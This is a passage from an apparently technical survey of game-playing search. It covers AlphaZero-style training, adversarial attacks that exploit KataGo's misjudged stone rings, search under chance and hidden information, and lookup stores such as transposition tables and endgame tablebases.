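In the example, 800 simulations give shares of 0.26, 0.725 and 0.015. The network's current probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 make the second part of the formula 1.04, and matching the shares exactly would lower it to 0.65. Training therefore raises B's probability, and the network comes to favour B without searching, whereas the search needed more than 80 simulations to prefer it. The next search starts from better probabilities and can use its simulations on harder problems. Soar's chunking worked on a similar principle.

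The value output learns from final results, which are noisy, but over millions of games the errors mostly cancel.

Two copies of one network could easily keep playing the same game. AlphaZero therefore added random noise to the move probabilities at the root of the search tree during training, and early in each game it chose moves with probability proportional to how often the search had visited them. Even so, the network learns only about positions that its own games reach, and the attacks on Go programs exploit this.

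### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016), the first of these programs, had a policy network trained on about 30 million positions from human games and a value network trained on positions from games it played against itself. It scored each leaf by averaging the value network's output with the result of a playout. DeepMind also used self-play to train a stronger policy network, but the search worked better with the one trained on human games. Its developers suspected that this was because human players consider a wider range of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single move.

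AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. According to Plaat, Go programs had been stuck at the level of strong amateurs for years, and experts had expected such a result to take at least another decade. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move in the middle of the board. DeepMind said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a person playing it at about one in 10,000.

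| Program | Policy trained on | Leaf score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games | Value network and playout, averaged | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Visit counts from its own searches | Value network | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Visit counts from its own searches | Value network | Go, chess, shogi |

AlphaGo Zero used no human games and no playouts, and it merged the two networks into one with two outputs. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish 8, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so it relied on its network to choose and judge positions better. A successor, MuZero, also learned its own model of how the game changes after each move.

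### Leela Chess Zero and KataGo in 2026

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers rebuilt it for chess as Leela Chess Zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) calls Leela the strongest neural chess engine and describes a design that closely follows AlphaZero's.

AlphaZero's network was convolutional, meaning that each layer combines the information on a square with that on adjacent squares. A bishop can attack a square seven steps away, so it takes several layers for the two squares to affect each other. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, in which every square can draw on every other square within one layer. They gave each pair of squares its own adjustable numbers, so that training could make a square on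 the same diagonal matter more than a nearby one. In a test on small networks, this raised the policy's accuracy to 59.3%, from 57.4% with a simpler scheme, which is a larger gain than the roughly 1.5 points from doubling the size of such a network.

Their largest network has 243 million weights. It learned from about 100 billion positions, taken from 500 million self-play games in which an earlier network searched 600 positions for each move. Monroe and Chalmers show a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish where Leela was far behind but had built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break. The network gives the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and puts the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after examining 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, but the game was drawn. Search cannot practically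 look far enough ahead to reach the end of a fortress, because neither side can make progress, so the evaluation has to identify the position as a draw.

Stockfish still beats Leela more often than it loses to it. In the final of Season 28 of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2025, Stockfish won 36 games, lost 21 and drew 43 (mytcecexperience, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025), a gap of about 50 Elo points under the conditions of that match. In earlier finals, Leela scored 48 out of 100 in Seasons 24 and 25, then 43 and 41.5 (Blass, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026). Leela missed the final in 2026, and a newer engine, Reckless, took its place (Chessdom, *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*).

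According to the release notes for Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.32.0*, users can also choose between several search algorithms, with "classic" as the default. Two of the options play directly from the policy or the value output.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the leading open-source Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, explain that it follows AlphaZero's training method with some additions. Its network also learns to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point at the end of the game. KataGo doesn't use these predictions when it plays, but they speed up training, because the ownership of 361 points provides much more information than a single win or loss.

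In July 2026 KataGo lost a three-game handicap match to Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player. According to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, Shin lost the first game badly, then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin began each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. In the second game Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Three handicap games are weak evidence about an even match, but they do suggest that KataGo, searching for 20 seconds a move, cannot always overcome a 17-point handicap against the best human player.

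### When an average hides a refutation

Averaging leaf evaluations makes a program less sensitive to one overestimated leaf, but it can also hide a reply that refutes a move. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to a move. After 29 of them, the position is worth 0.6 to the program, but the last reply lets the opponent force a win, for a value of −1. Another move is worth 0.3 after any reply. Minimax gives the first move a value of −1 and rejects it. If MCTS visited all 30 replies equally often, it would value the first move at (29 × 0.6 − 1)/30 ≈ 0.55 and choose it.

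The selection rule is supposed to prevent this by sending simulations to the opponent's best reply. It can only do so once it has tried that reply, and here the policy matters. Say the policy gives the refutation a probability of 0.001, and the program starts each untried reply at the average value found so far. As long as the replies all look alike, the rule distributes visits in proportion to P, so the refutation gets its first visit after about 1,000 simulations. From then on it attracts every simulation that reaches the position, but the earlier ones still weigh on the average. It takes 231 visits to the refutation to bring the move below 0.3:

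(1,000 × 0.6 − 231) / 1,231 = 0.2998

Even then the bad move has the most visits, and the program would play it if time ran out. As a safeguard, AlphaGo searched longer when the most visited move was not the one with the highest average value.

Refutations that need two surprising moves take far longer to find. If the second move has an estimated probability of 0.01, and the position looks fine for the program until that move appears, the search first tries it after about 100,000 simulations.

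In 2010 Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman coined the term *search trap* for a position in which a player who makes the wrong move loses by force within a few plies. They found such traps surprisingly often in chess, even in grandmasters' games, and considered them unlikely in Go. UCT missed traps that a shallow minimax search would find, and often searched much deeper lines instead. This helps explain why sampling became the dominant method in Go years before it was competitive in chess. A good value network reduces the danger because it may rate the position as lost before the search has played out the loss.

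### When the policy is wrong and the value is right

Search can correct a policy's mistake if the value network rates the better move higher. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's policy ranks a wrong move first, even though the solution ranked first at some earlier stage of the network's calculation. Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, while the policy usually favors a quiet move. But in 97% of the puzzles, the value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's choice.

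Sandmann and colleagues then ran the search that Leela uses in training. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and in 99.4% of the puzzles that move received the most visits. In one of their examples, the policy gives a mate in two a probability of 5.8%. By the calculation above, the rule would select such a move within about 17 simulations, and after that a high value brings it more visits.

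Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026), in *V-VLAPS*, tested how much a learned value estimate helps tree search plan the actions of a simulated robot arm. A pretrained model proposed the actions. One version of the search selected among them using only the model's proposals and the visit counts, while the other also used the value estimate. With 10 minutes per task, both versions succeeded 87.4% of the time. With 30 minutes, the version with the value estimate succeeded in 91.6% of tasks and the other in 88.4%. Near the start of a task, the value estimate could not separate the options because they all looked about equally far from success. It began to help only when the search got deep enough for the options to look different. Each figure combines five sets of 100 attempts, so the gap of about three points is suggestive at best.

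If the value network gives every move the same score, the search relies on the policy to choose among them. This does little harm when the moves are about equal, but it can lose the game when one of them is a losing move that the network has scored wrongly.

### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for such failures in KataGo by training a second network, the attacker, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They updated the attacker only on its own moves. The attacker also used MCTS, but at KataGo's turns in the tree it drew the reply from KataGo's policy network, so the search evaluated moves against the replies KataGo was likely to make rather than the best ones.

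The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It left stray stones in KataGo's territory and induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while those stones still reduced KataGo's score. After KataGo was given a simple rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected version. The new attacker lured KataGo into surrounding a small group with a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game KataGo put its own chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attack also worked without the passing rule:

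| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human player at 4,096 visits. Increasing the search about 2,400-fold, to ten million visits, raised its share of wins from 2.7% to 28%. But a search that large is impractical, because it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

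The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. People can use its method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong player, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

The selection rule explains part of the failure. If the value network treats the ring as safe, it gives leaves roughly the same high score whether or not KataGo rescues the ring. Visits then follow the policy, which also gives the rescuing moves a low probability. Only simulations that reach the capture, or a position just before it, return a different value.

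Nor does averaging thousands of leaves remove an error that they have in common. If the error of each leaf has a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average over n leaves has an error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors in the leaf value estimates are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging 4,096 leaves reduces the error to about 0.003. But if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average stays above about 0.14 however many leaves the program adds.

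### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped working and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks, which had been trained on more such positions, and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might judge whether a group is alive using a local procedure that fails on large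 rings. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article on the same experiments, also reports a result for the December 2023 network with a larger search budget.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
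| After nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The vision transformer is also a weaker player than KataGo. It needs about 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best humans, while KataGo passes that level with 64 visits.

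More search almost completely fixed some weaknesses. The newly trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when its opponent used eight times as many visits. Deeper search also made the gift attack much less effective. In that attack, KataGo gives up two stones for nothing and then can't make the recapture it needs because the rules forbid repeating a position. Other ring attacks still won around half their games at 65,536 visits, 16 times the number at which KataGo had already seemed far stronger than human players.

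The vision transformer's results are evidence against the idea that convolution causes the weakness. The transformer even lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likelier cause. Both sides in a training game use the same network, so if the network wrongly treats a ring as safe, neither side tries to capture the ring and the result never exposes the error.

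Each defended program defended well against the attacks it had trained on, but failed against variants in which the ring was a different size or the stones inside it formed a different shape. These differences hardly matter to a human defender. Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new variants took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

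## Looking ahead with unknown rules, chance or hidden cards

KataGo misjudged rings of stones, but it could always calculate exactly how a move would change the board. A program can't do that when the next position depends on dice, when it doesn't know the rules, or when the opponent holds hidden cards. It can still look ahead, but it needs a substitute for the exact next position.

### Averaging over the dice

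*Expectiminimax*, which Donald Michie described in 1966, extends minimax to games with dice or shuffled cards. It values leaves and the two players' turns as minimax does. If chance decides what follows position s, its value V(s) is the sum of P(s′) × V(s′) over every possible next position s′, where P(s′) is the probability of s′.

In the following example, the program chooses between moves A and B. The opponent then rolls one die and picks one of two replies.

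| Move | Leaves after a roll of 1 to 5 | Leaves after a 6 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 or 7 | −8 or 5 | 5/6 × 4 + 1/6 × (−8) | 2 |
| B | 1 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 | 1 |

The program plays A. If it treated the die as a second opponent, it would value A at −8 and play B.

Averaging requires more of the evaluation function because the sizes of the leaf values matter as well as their order. Minimax uses only the order, so changing the values without reordering them never changes its choice. In this example, replacing −8 with −16 keeps the order the same but lowers A's average to 0.67, which makes B the better move.

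Chance also makes the tree much wider, as in backgammon, so deep search takes more computation. In *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games* (2027, released November 2026), Cohen-Solal and Cazenave reduce this computation by extending Unbounded Minimax to games of chance. At each chance event, their program samples one outcome according to the odds instead of examining them all, but it still uses the exact probabilities to back up values.

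They compared search algorithms on eight games, including backgammon and Kingdomino. Each algorithm played 1,800 matches per game, using 30 separately trained evaluation networks. The opponent was always ordinary expectiminimax, which ran faster because it evaluated positions in batches. Scores range from −100 for losing every match to 100 for winning every match.

| Algorithm | 10 seconds per move | 1 second per move |
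|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, tracking solved positions | +6.8 | +1.5 |
| The same, playing the most often selected move | +5.0 | +4.7 |
| Ordinary expectiminimax | −6.0 | −5.1 |
| MCTS with a learned evaluation | −7.2 | −11.1 |
| MCTS with random playouts | −55.7 | −70.2 |

The learned evaluation mattered far more than the choice among the top four algorithms. Part of the new method's lead also comes from tracking solved positions, since ordinary expectiminimax with a similar addition scored −1.0 at 10 seconds. One game, Shogun, accounts for most of the poor result for MCTS with a learned evaluation. Without Shogun, its average at 10 seconds rises to about +0.6, compared with +5.1 for the unbounded method and −3.4 for ordinary expectiminimax. None of the MCTS versions had a policy network, so the comparison provides little evidence about AlphaZero's kind of search.

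### MuZero's learned model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced a program that looks ahead without knowing the rules. MuZero learns three functions, all of them neural networks:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The board or screen images so far | An internal state, which is a list of numbers |
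| Dynamics | An internal state and a move | The next internal state and any immediate reward |
| Prediction | An internal state | A probability for each move, and a value |

To choose a move, MuZero encodes the real board once, as the root of its tree, and then runs MCTS much as AlphaZero does. When a simulation reaches a new leaf, the dynamics function calculates an internal state for it from the previous state and the move. The prediction function then supplies the move probabilities and the value. MuZero never constructs the board that the moves would produce. Below the root, it doesn't check whether moves are legal and relies on the policy to give illegal moves a low probability.

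Training starts from a position in a recorded game and feeds the next five real moves through the dynamics function. After each move, it compares the predicted move probabilities with the search's visit shares recorded at that point, the predicted value with the later result, and the predicted reward with the actual reward. Training never compares the internal state with the board, so two boards could share one internal state if the same moves were good in both and led to the same results.

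MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record for average score across 57 Atari video games.

A learned model makes errors, and they accumulate during lookahead because each step starts from the output of the last. If each step had a 98% chance of preserving the relevant facts, they would still be intact after five steps 90% of the time, but after 20 steps only 67% of the time. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compared the model's predictions with actual returns from MuZero's own play. The predictions were inaccurate even though the model was trained on data from that kind of play.

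Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, made the errors visible by training an extra network to turn internal states back into pictures. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the stones were still clear after a few steps but blurred after 20. In three Atari games the errors grew faster, and small moving objects such as the ball in Pong blurred or disappeared. The extra network may have made the internal states keep more of the picture than an ordinary MuZero's would, though it had little overall effect on playing strength.

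Guei and colleagues found that search compensated for much of the inaccuracy, but that very large trees could weaken play. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw no such decline in Go. MuZero matched a search using the real rules, even with up to 10 seconds of search per move, about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari, the gains from search levelled off at around 100 simulations. Guei and colleagues used much smaller networks, which may explain the difference.

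MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state for each move, so it can't represent a die roll. MuZero also doesn't handle games like poker, where the program needs to consider what the opponent knows.

### Why a bet has no fixed value

In a small bluffing game, Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and Bob can't see it. If Ann checks, the game ends, and she wins Bob's chip with the high card or loses her own with the low one. If she bets a second chip, Bob can fold and lose one chip, or call, in which case the winner gains two.

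Ann should always bet the high card, since this wins at least as much as checking. Whether Bob should call depends on how often Ann also bets the low card:

| Ann bets the low card | Chance that a bet means the high card | Bob's result from calling | Bob's result from folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | −2 | −1 |
| One time in three | 75% | −1 | −1 |
| Always | 50% | 0 | −1 |

The chips on the table are the same in all three rows, so the visible position alone can't determine the value of calling. Bob also needs a belief about the hidden card, and that belief depends on Ann's policy.

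The value of Ann's bluff with a low card depends on how she would have played a high one. If she checked every high card, a bet would always mean a low one. Bob would then always call, and each bluff would lose two chips. More generally, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that a decision's value depends on how the players acted earlier and on how they would have acted with other hidden information.

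With best play, Ann bluffs a third of the time when she has a low card, and Bob calls two-thirds of her bets. Neither can then gain by changing policy, and Ann wins a third of a chip per game on average. Both players have to randomise, because an opponent could exploit any fixed habit.

### What goes wrong with guessed cards

A simple way to reuse ordinary lookahead is to guess the hidden cards many times, solve the game for each guess as if all the cards were face up, and average the results. But this assumes the program can see cards that will be hidden when it plays.

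Suppose a program can take one point now, or wait a turn and name the colour of a face-down card, which is equally likely to be red or black. It gains two points if it is right and loses two if it is wrong, so waiting is worth 0 on average. The program evaluates waiting by guessing the card's colour and looking ahead as if the guess were true. Whether it guesses red or black, it names that colour in the lookahead and gains two points. The average is therefore 2, so the program passes up the certain point, even though it still won't know the colour when it has to name it.

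More guesses don't help, because each one contains the same mistake. The method also undervalues gathering information. If the program could give up half a point to look at the card, doing so would be worth 1.5, the best choice available. But the lookahead already values waiting at 2, so giving up points to look seems like a waste.

To fix this, the program must choose the same action in all the situations it can't tell apart. In the example, it would have to name one colour for both guesses, and the average would correctly come to 0.

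### Searching over beliefs

ReBeL, a poker program that Facebook researchers introduced in 2020, includes beliefs in the position. Its *public belief state* consists of everything that every player has seen, plus a probability for each hand that each player might hold. In the bluffing game, Ann starts with a 50% chance of holding the high card. If she bluffs one time in three, a bet raises this to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 75%. Once the position includes these probabilities, it has a definite value under best play that a network can learn to estimate.

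ReBeL builds a small tree and uses *counterfactual regret minimisation* to improve both players' policies over many rounds. For each possible hand, it calculates how much better each action would have done than the current policy, and shifts probability towards the better actions. The search can't just take the largest or smallest value at each step, because changing a policy also changes the beliefs further down the tree.

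If Ann currently always bluffs and Bob calls half the time, Bob loses 0.5 chips on average after a bet. He would have lost nothing on average by calling every time, so his policy shifts towards calling. Ann then loses two chips when Bob calls her bluff but only one when she checks, so her policy shifts towards checking low cards. The policies keep overshooting, but their averages over many rounds approach Ann bluffing with one low card in three and Bob calling two bets in three. In a larger game, a value network scores the belief state that the current policies produce at each leaf of the search. ReBeL trains that network on the results of its own searches.

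*Student of Games* (2021), from DeepMind, combines this kind of calculation with a tree that grows during the search, as in MCTS. The same algorithm plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose location is usually hidden. In chess and Go nothing is hidden, so each belief state is just an ordinary position.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) points out that these methods need a list of the possible hidden states. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 two-card hands, but the card game Legends of Code and Magic has about 2^101 possible hidden states, or roughly 10^30, at the start of the battle phase. *SkyNet* (2026) avoids the list by using MuZero's internal state as a rough belief about the hidden state, with extra training to predict the game's outcome.

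In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) developed search methods for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces occupy or can move to. Their program, Obscuro, was the first to play it better than people. It ran on consumer hardware and used Stockfish's evaluation function.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind (2022) judged tree search too hard to scale to this many possibilities, so its program DeepNash chose moves directly from a neural network. DeepNash did well on a Stratego website, but at the 2023 world championship it lost 9 of 28 demonstration games, including one to Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

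Sokota and colleagues brought lookahead back with Ataraxos. One network proposes moves and estimates the values of positions, and a second predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of those pieces from the second network. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements, lets the first network play both sides for up to 40 plies, and averages the values of the positions reached. During this play, the network chooses moves using only what the player to move could see, so the search avoids the face-down card mistake.

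Ataraxos doesn't simply play the move with the highest average. It adjusts the network's move probabilities, roughly by

new P(move) ∝ old P(move) × e^(Q/0.02)

where Q is the move's average value and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. (The full formula also pulls slightly towards random play.) If two moves have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the second is worth 0.02 more, the new probabilities are 0.46 and 0.54. The program then picks a move at random with these probabilities, which keeps its bluffs hard to read.

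In a 20-game match, Ataraxos beat Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, while Ataraxos did not adapt. Sokota and colleagues also measured what each part of the search contributed:

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 2,095 |
| Full search, about 1.3 seconds per move | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent has played at random | 2,148 |
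| Search with no penalty for departing from the network's policy | 1,733 |

The full search added 123 points, equivalent to an expected score of about 67% against the network alone. Without the penalty, the search made the program far weaker than it was with no search, because it found moves that worked against its own network's usual play but failed against other opponents.

The 2026 version of the paper also covers Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces per side. The network alone beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. The version with search then beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had already practised against a similar player for 50 games. Two 50-game series are too short to measure the gain from search precisely, but an improvement is consistent with the Stratego ratings.

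### AlphaDefect and the leaked rewards

*Slay the Spire 2* is a single-player video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and uses it in a series of fights. The player can see which cards remain in the draw pile, but not their order. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) trained a network for each of six characters. At the highest standard difficulty, the networks won 62–77% of games without search and 68–80% when search was used in the hardest fights. On the same random seeds, which fix the game's starting conditions, search raised the win rate by 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points.

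AlphaDefect shuffles the draw pile and resets the random number generators before each simulation. It uses one of two search methods, depending on the version of the game. The first plays up to four candidate actions in the same sampled worlds, continues each for 12 decisions, and overrides the network's choice only if another action is better by more than two standard errors. The second is a tree search with 32 simulations. Increasing these to 128 or 256 made no measurable difference, so Chen and colleagues suspected that the value estimates limited the search.

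Until November 17, 2026, a leak let the tree search choose moves during a fight using information no human player could have had. The game used separate random number generators for the rewards after a fight, and the program failed to reset them. A simulation that reached the reward screen therefore showed the gold, potions and relics the player would really receive.

After fixing the leak, Chen and colleagues repeated 3,000 games with one character, the Fool, on the same seeds. The win rate was 68.0%, 0.4 points lower than before, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 0.9 higher. Reusing the seeds narrowed this interval to 1.3 points either way, compared with about 2.4 for two independent sets of 3,000 games. The leak therefore had little effect on the published result, so it would have been hard to detect from the win rate. Even a test version that could see the entire true future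 won only 2.8 points more often, with an interval from 0.0 to 5.5, on 618 positions before the final bosses.

A more direct test is to change only the hidden information. The tester keeps the visible position and the simulation's random numbers the same, replaces the real rewards or the real order of the draw pile, and runs the search again. If the search has no access to the hidden data, it must return the same values and move. A single difference proves that hidden data has leaked into the search, so the tester doesn't need to run thousands of games.

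Hidden information can also enter through training. AlphaDefect's value network received the real draw order as an input during training, but the search replaces that input with zeros. Chen and colleagues tested the effect on 359 positions and found that the network's estimates matched the outcomes of simulated play equally well with and without the hidden data.

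## What game programs look up instead of working out

AlphaDefect's search had access to rewards that should have been hidden from it, but most strong game programs use stored information legitimately. Much of that information comes from earlier lookahead.

| Store | What an entry holds | When the program consults it | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening book | Moves for an early position | Before it starts to search | Past games or long searches |
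| Transposition table | The value and best move found for a position | At nearly every position in the tree | The program's own search |
| Endgame tablebase | The result with best play, often with the distance to a win | When few pieces remain, on the board or in the tree | Calculation backwards from finished games |
| Collection of similar positions | Boards from past games, with the moves and results that followed | Once per move, before the search | Past games |

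The first three stores require an exact match. The fourth is much rarer and works like vector search.

### Samuel's saved positions

Samuel's checkers program could also learn by rote, saving positions from its games with the scores its searches had given them. When a later search stopped at a saved position, the program used the saved score instead of its evaluation formula. If that score came from a three-ply search, a new three-ply search ending there effectively looked six plies ahead along that line. The program could then save the new result and build on it in later searches. *Samuel’s Checkers Player*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that this saved time and deepened later searches.

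Samuel rated the program a "better-than-average novice" once it had saved about 53,000 positions. The saved positions helped most in openings and endings, but did little for the middle game, where exact repeats are rare.

Saved scores also caused trouble in won positions. If one saved position is three plies from victory and another is 19, but both have the same score, nothing makes the program choose the quicker win, and it may never finish the game. Samuel addressed this by having the program shrink a score slightly at each ply as it backed the score up, so that nearer wins scored higher.

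### Opening books

An opening book lists moves for positions that occur early in many games. If the current position is in the book, the program can play a listed move without searching. *Chess_db* (2026), a paper on software for large collections of chess games, describes a table that could serve as an opening book. Each entry is keyed by an encoding of a position and lists the moves players chose there and how often each one won. Games that reach the same position by different move orders contribute to the same entry.

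These frequencies measure results in past games, which can differ from a move's value under best play. Suppose one move won 54% of 900 games and another won 65% of 20 games. The 65% figure has a standard error of about 11 points, so the difference could easily be luck. The players who chose the rarer move may also have been stronger than their opponents.

Other books contain search results. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a book with evaluations of all 184,275 Connect Four positions eight plies into the game. Computing them took just over five hours on 16 processor cores, and a program with the book can evaluate positions almost instantly.

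### Transposition tables

A program fills its transposition table while it searches. In noughts and crosses, the full game tree has 549,946 nodes but only 5,478 distinct positions, so the table can cut minimax's work to about a hundredth.

The program needs a quick way to recognise a position it has already searched. The usual method is *Zobrist hashing*, which UC Irvine's lecture notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) explain. Before the first game, the program assigns a random number to every combination of a piece and a square. It then combines the numbers for the pieces on the board into a key, usually with XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

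Three of these numbers are enough for the noughts and crosses transposition described earlier:

| Mark and square | Random number |
|---|---|
| X in the centre | 0110 |
| O in the top left | 1100 |
| X in the bottom right | 1011 |

If X starts in the centre, the key is 0110. O's move changes it to 0110 XOR 1100 = 1010, and X's second move changes it to 1010 XOR 1011 = 0001. If X starts in the bottom right instead, the key goes from 1011 to 0111 and then to 0001. Both orders give the same key, so the program looks in the same place in the table.

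Applying XOR twice with the same number restores the original key, so moves are easy to take back. Mediocre Chess, a programming guide, gives the example of a rook moving from a2 to a3. The program removes the number for a rook on a2 and adds the one for a rook on a3, without changing the other pieces' contributions to the key. Stockfish's neural network saves work in a similar way when it updates its sums after a move.

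Four binary digits give only 16 keys, so different noughts and crosses positions would often share a key. Chess programs commonly use keys of 64 binary digits. With 100 million positions stored, the chance that a new position shares a key with any of them is about five in a trillion.

Zobrist keys don't show how similar two positions are. The two Go boards that differed on one point had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but their Zobrist keys would be unrelated.

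A key match doesn't always let the program skip the search. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, lists the usual contents of an entry: a search depth, a value, a label and optionally a best move. The label records whether the value is exact, a lower bound or an upper bound, because an alpha-beta cutoff often establishes only a bound. Suppose the program reaches a stored position with six plies left to search, alpha at 4 and beta at 6:

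| Stored entry | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Depth 8, exactly 5 | Uses 5 without searching |
| Depth 8, at least 7 | Stops searching here, because 7 is above beta |
| Depth 8, at most 7 | Searches, because the value could still be anything up to 7 |
| Depth 3, exactly 5 | Searches, but tries the stored best move first |

The table can also return a wrong value when the result depends on earlier moves. Lecture slides from the University of Denver call this the graph history interaction problem. In chess, for example, a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. Suppose a stored value of +3 depends on a line through a position that has already occurred twice in the current game. The opponent can now claim a draw in that line, but the key describes only the present position, so the table still returns +3.

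### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase covers every position with a particular set of pieces. A program builds it by *retrograde analysis*, which starts from finished games and works backwards:

1. List every legal position with these pieces, for each side to move, and mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Step back one move from each lost position. Any position from which a player can reach it is won for that player.
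3. Step back one move from each won position. A position is lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new positions receive a mark. The remaining positions are draws.

Here is part of the calculation for king and queen against king:

| Plies to mate | To move | White king | White queen | Black king | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
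| 0 | Black | c6 | b7 | b8 | Checkmate |
| 0 | Black | c6 | d7 | d8 | Checkmate |
| 1 | White | c6 | h7 | b8 | Queen to b7 is mate |
| 1 | White | c6 | h7 | d8 | Queen to d7 is mate |
| 2 | Black | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black can move only to b8 or d8, and both lose |
| 3 | White | c5 | h7 | c8 | King to c6 |

The program also needs the result of every possible capture. If Black can take the queen, for instance, only the kings remain and the game is drawn. Programmers therefore build the tables for smaller sets of pieces first.

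Lookahead would find this mate in three plies. Retrograde analysis can also find wins hundreds of moves long, because its workload depends mainly on the number of positions, not the length of the line. The resulting tables still need checking. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes comparing the number of positions in newly built tables with an independent count, and the longest mate with a figure from a 1970 doctoral thesis. The paper also describes a neural network with one exact-match row for each position, so a network can itself be a lookup table.

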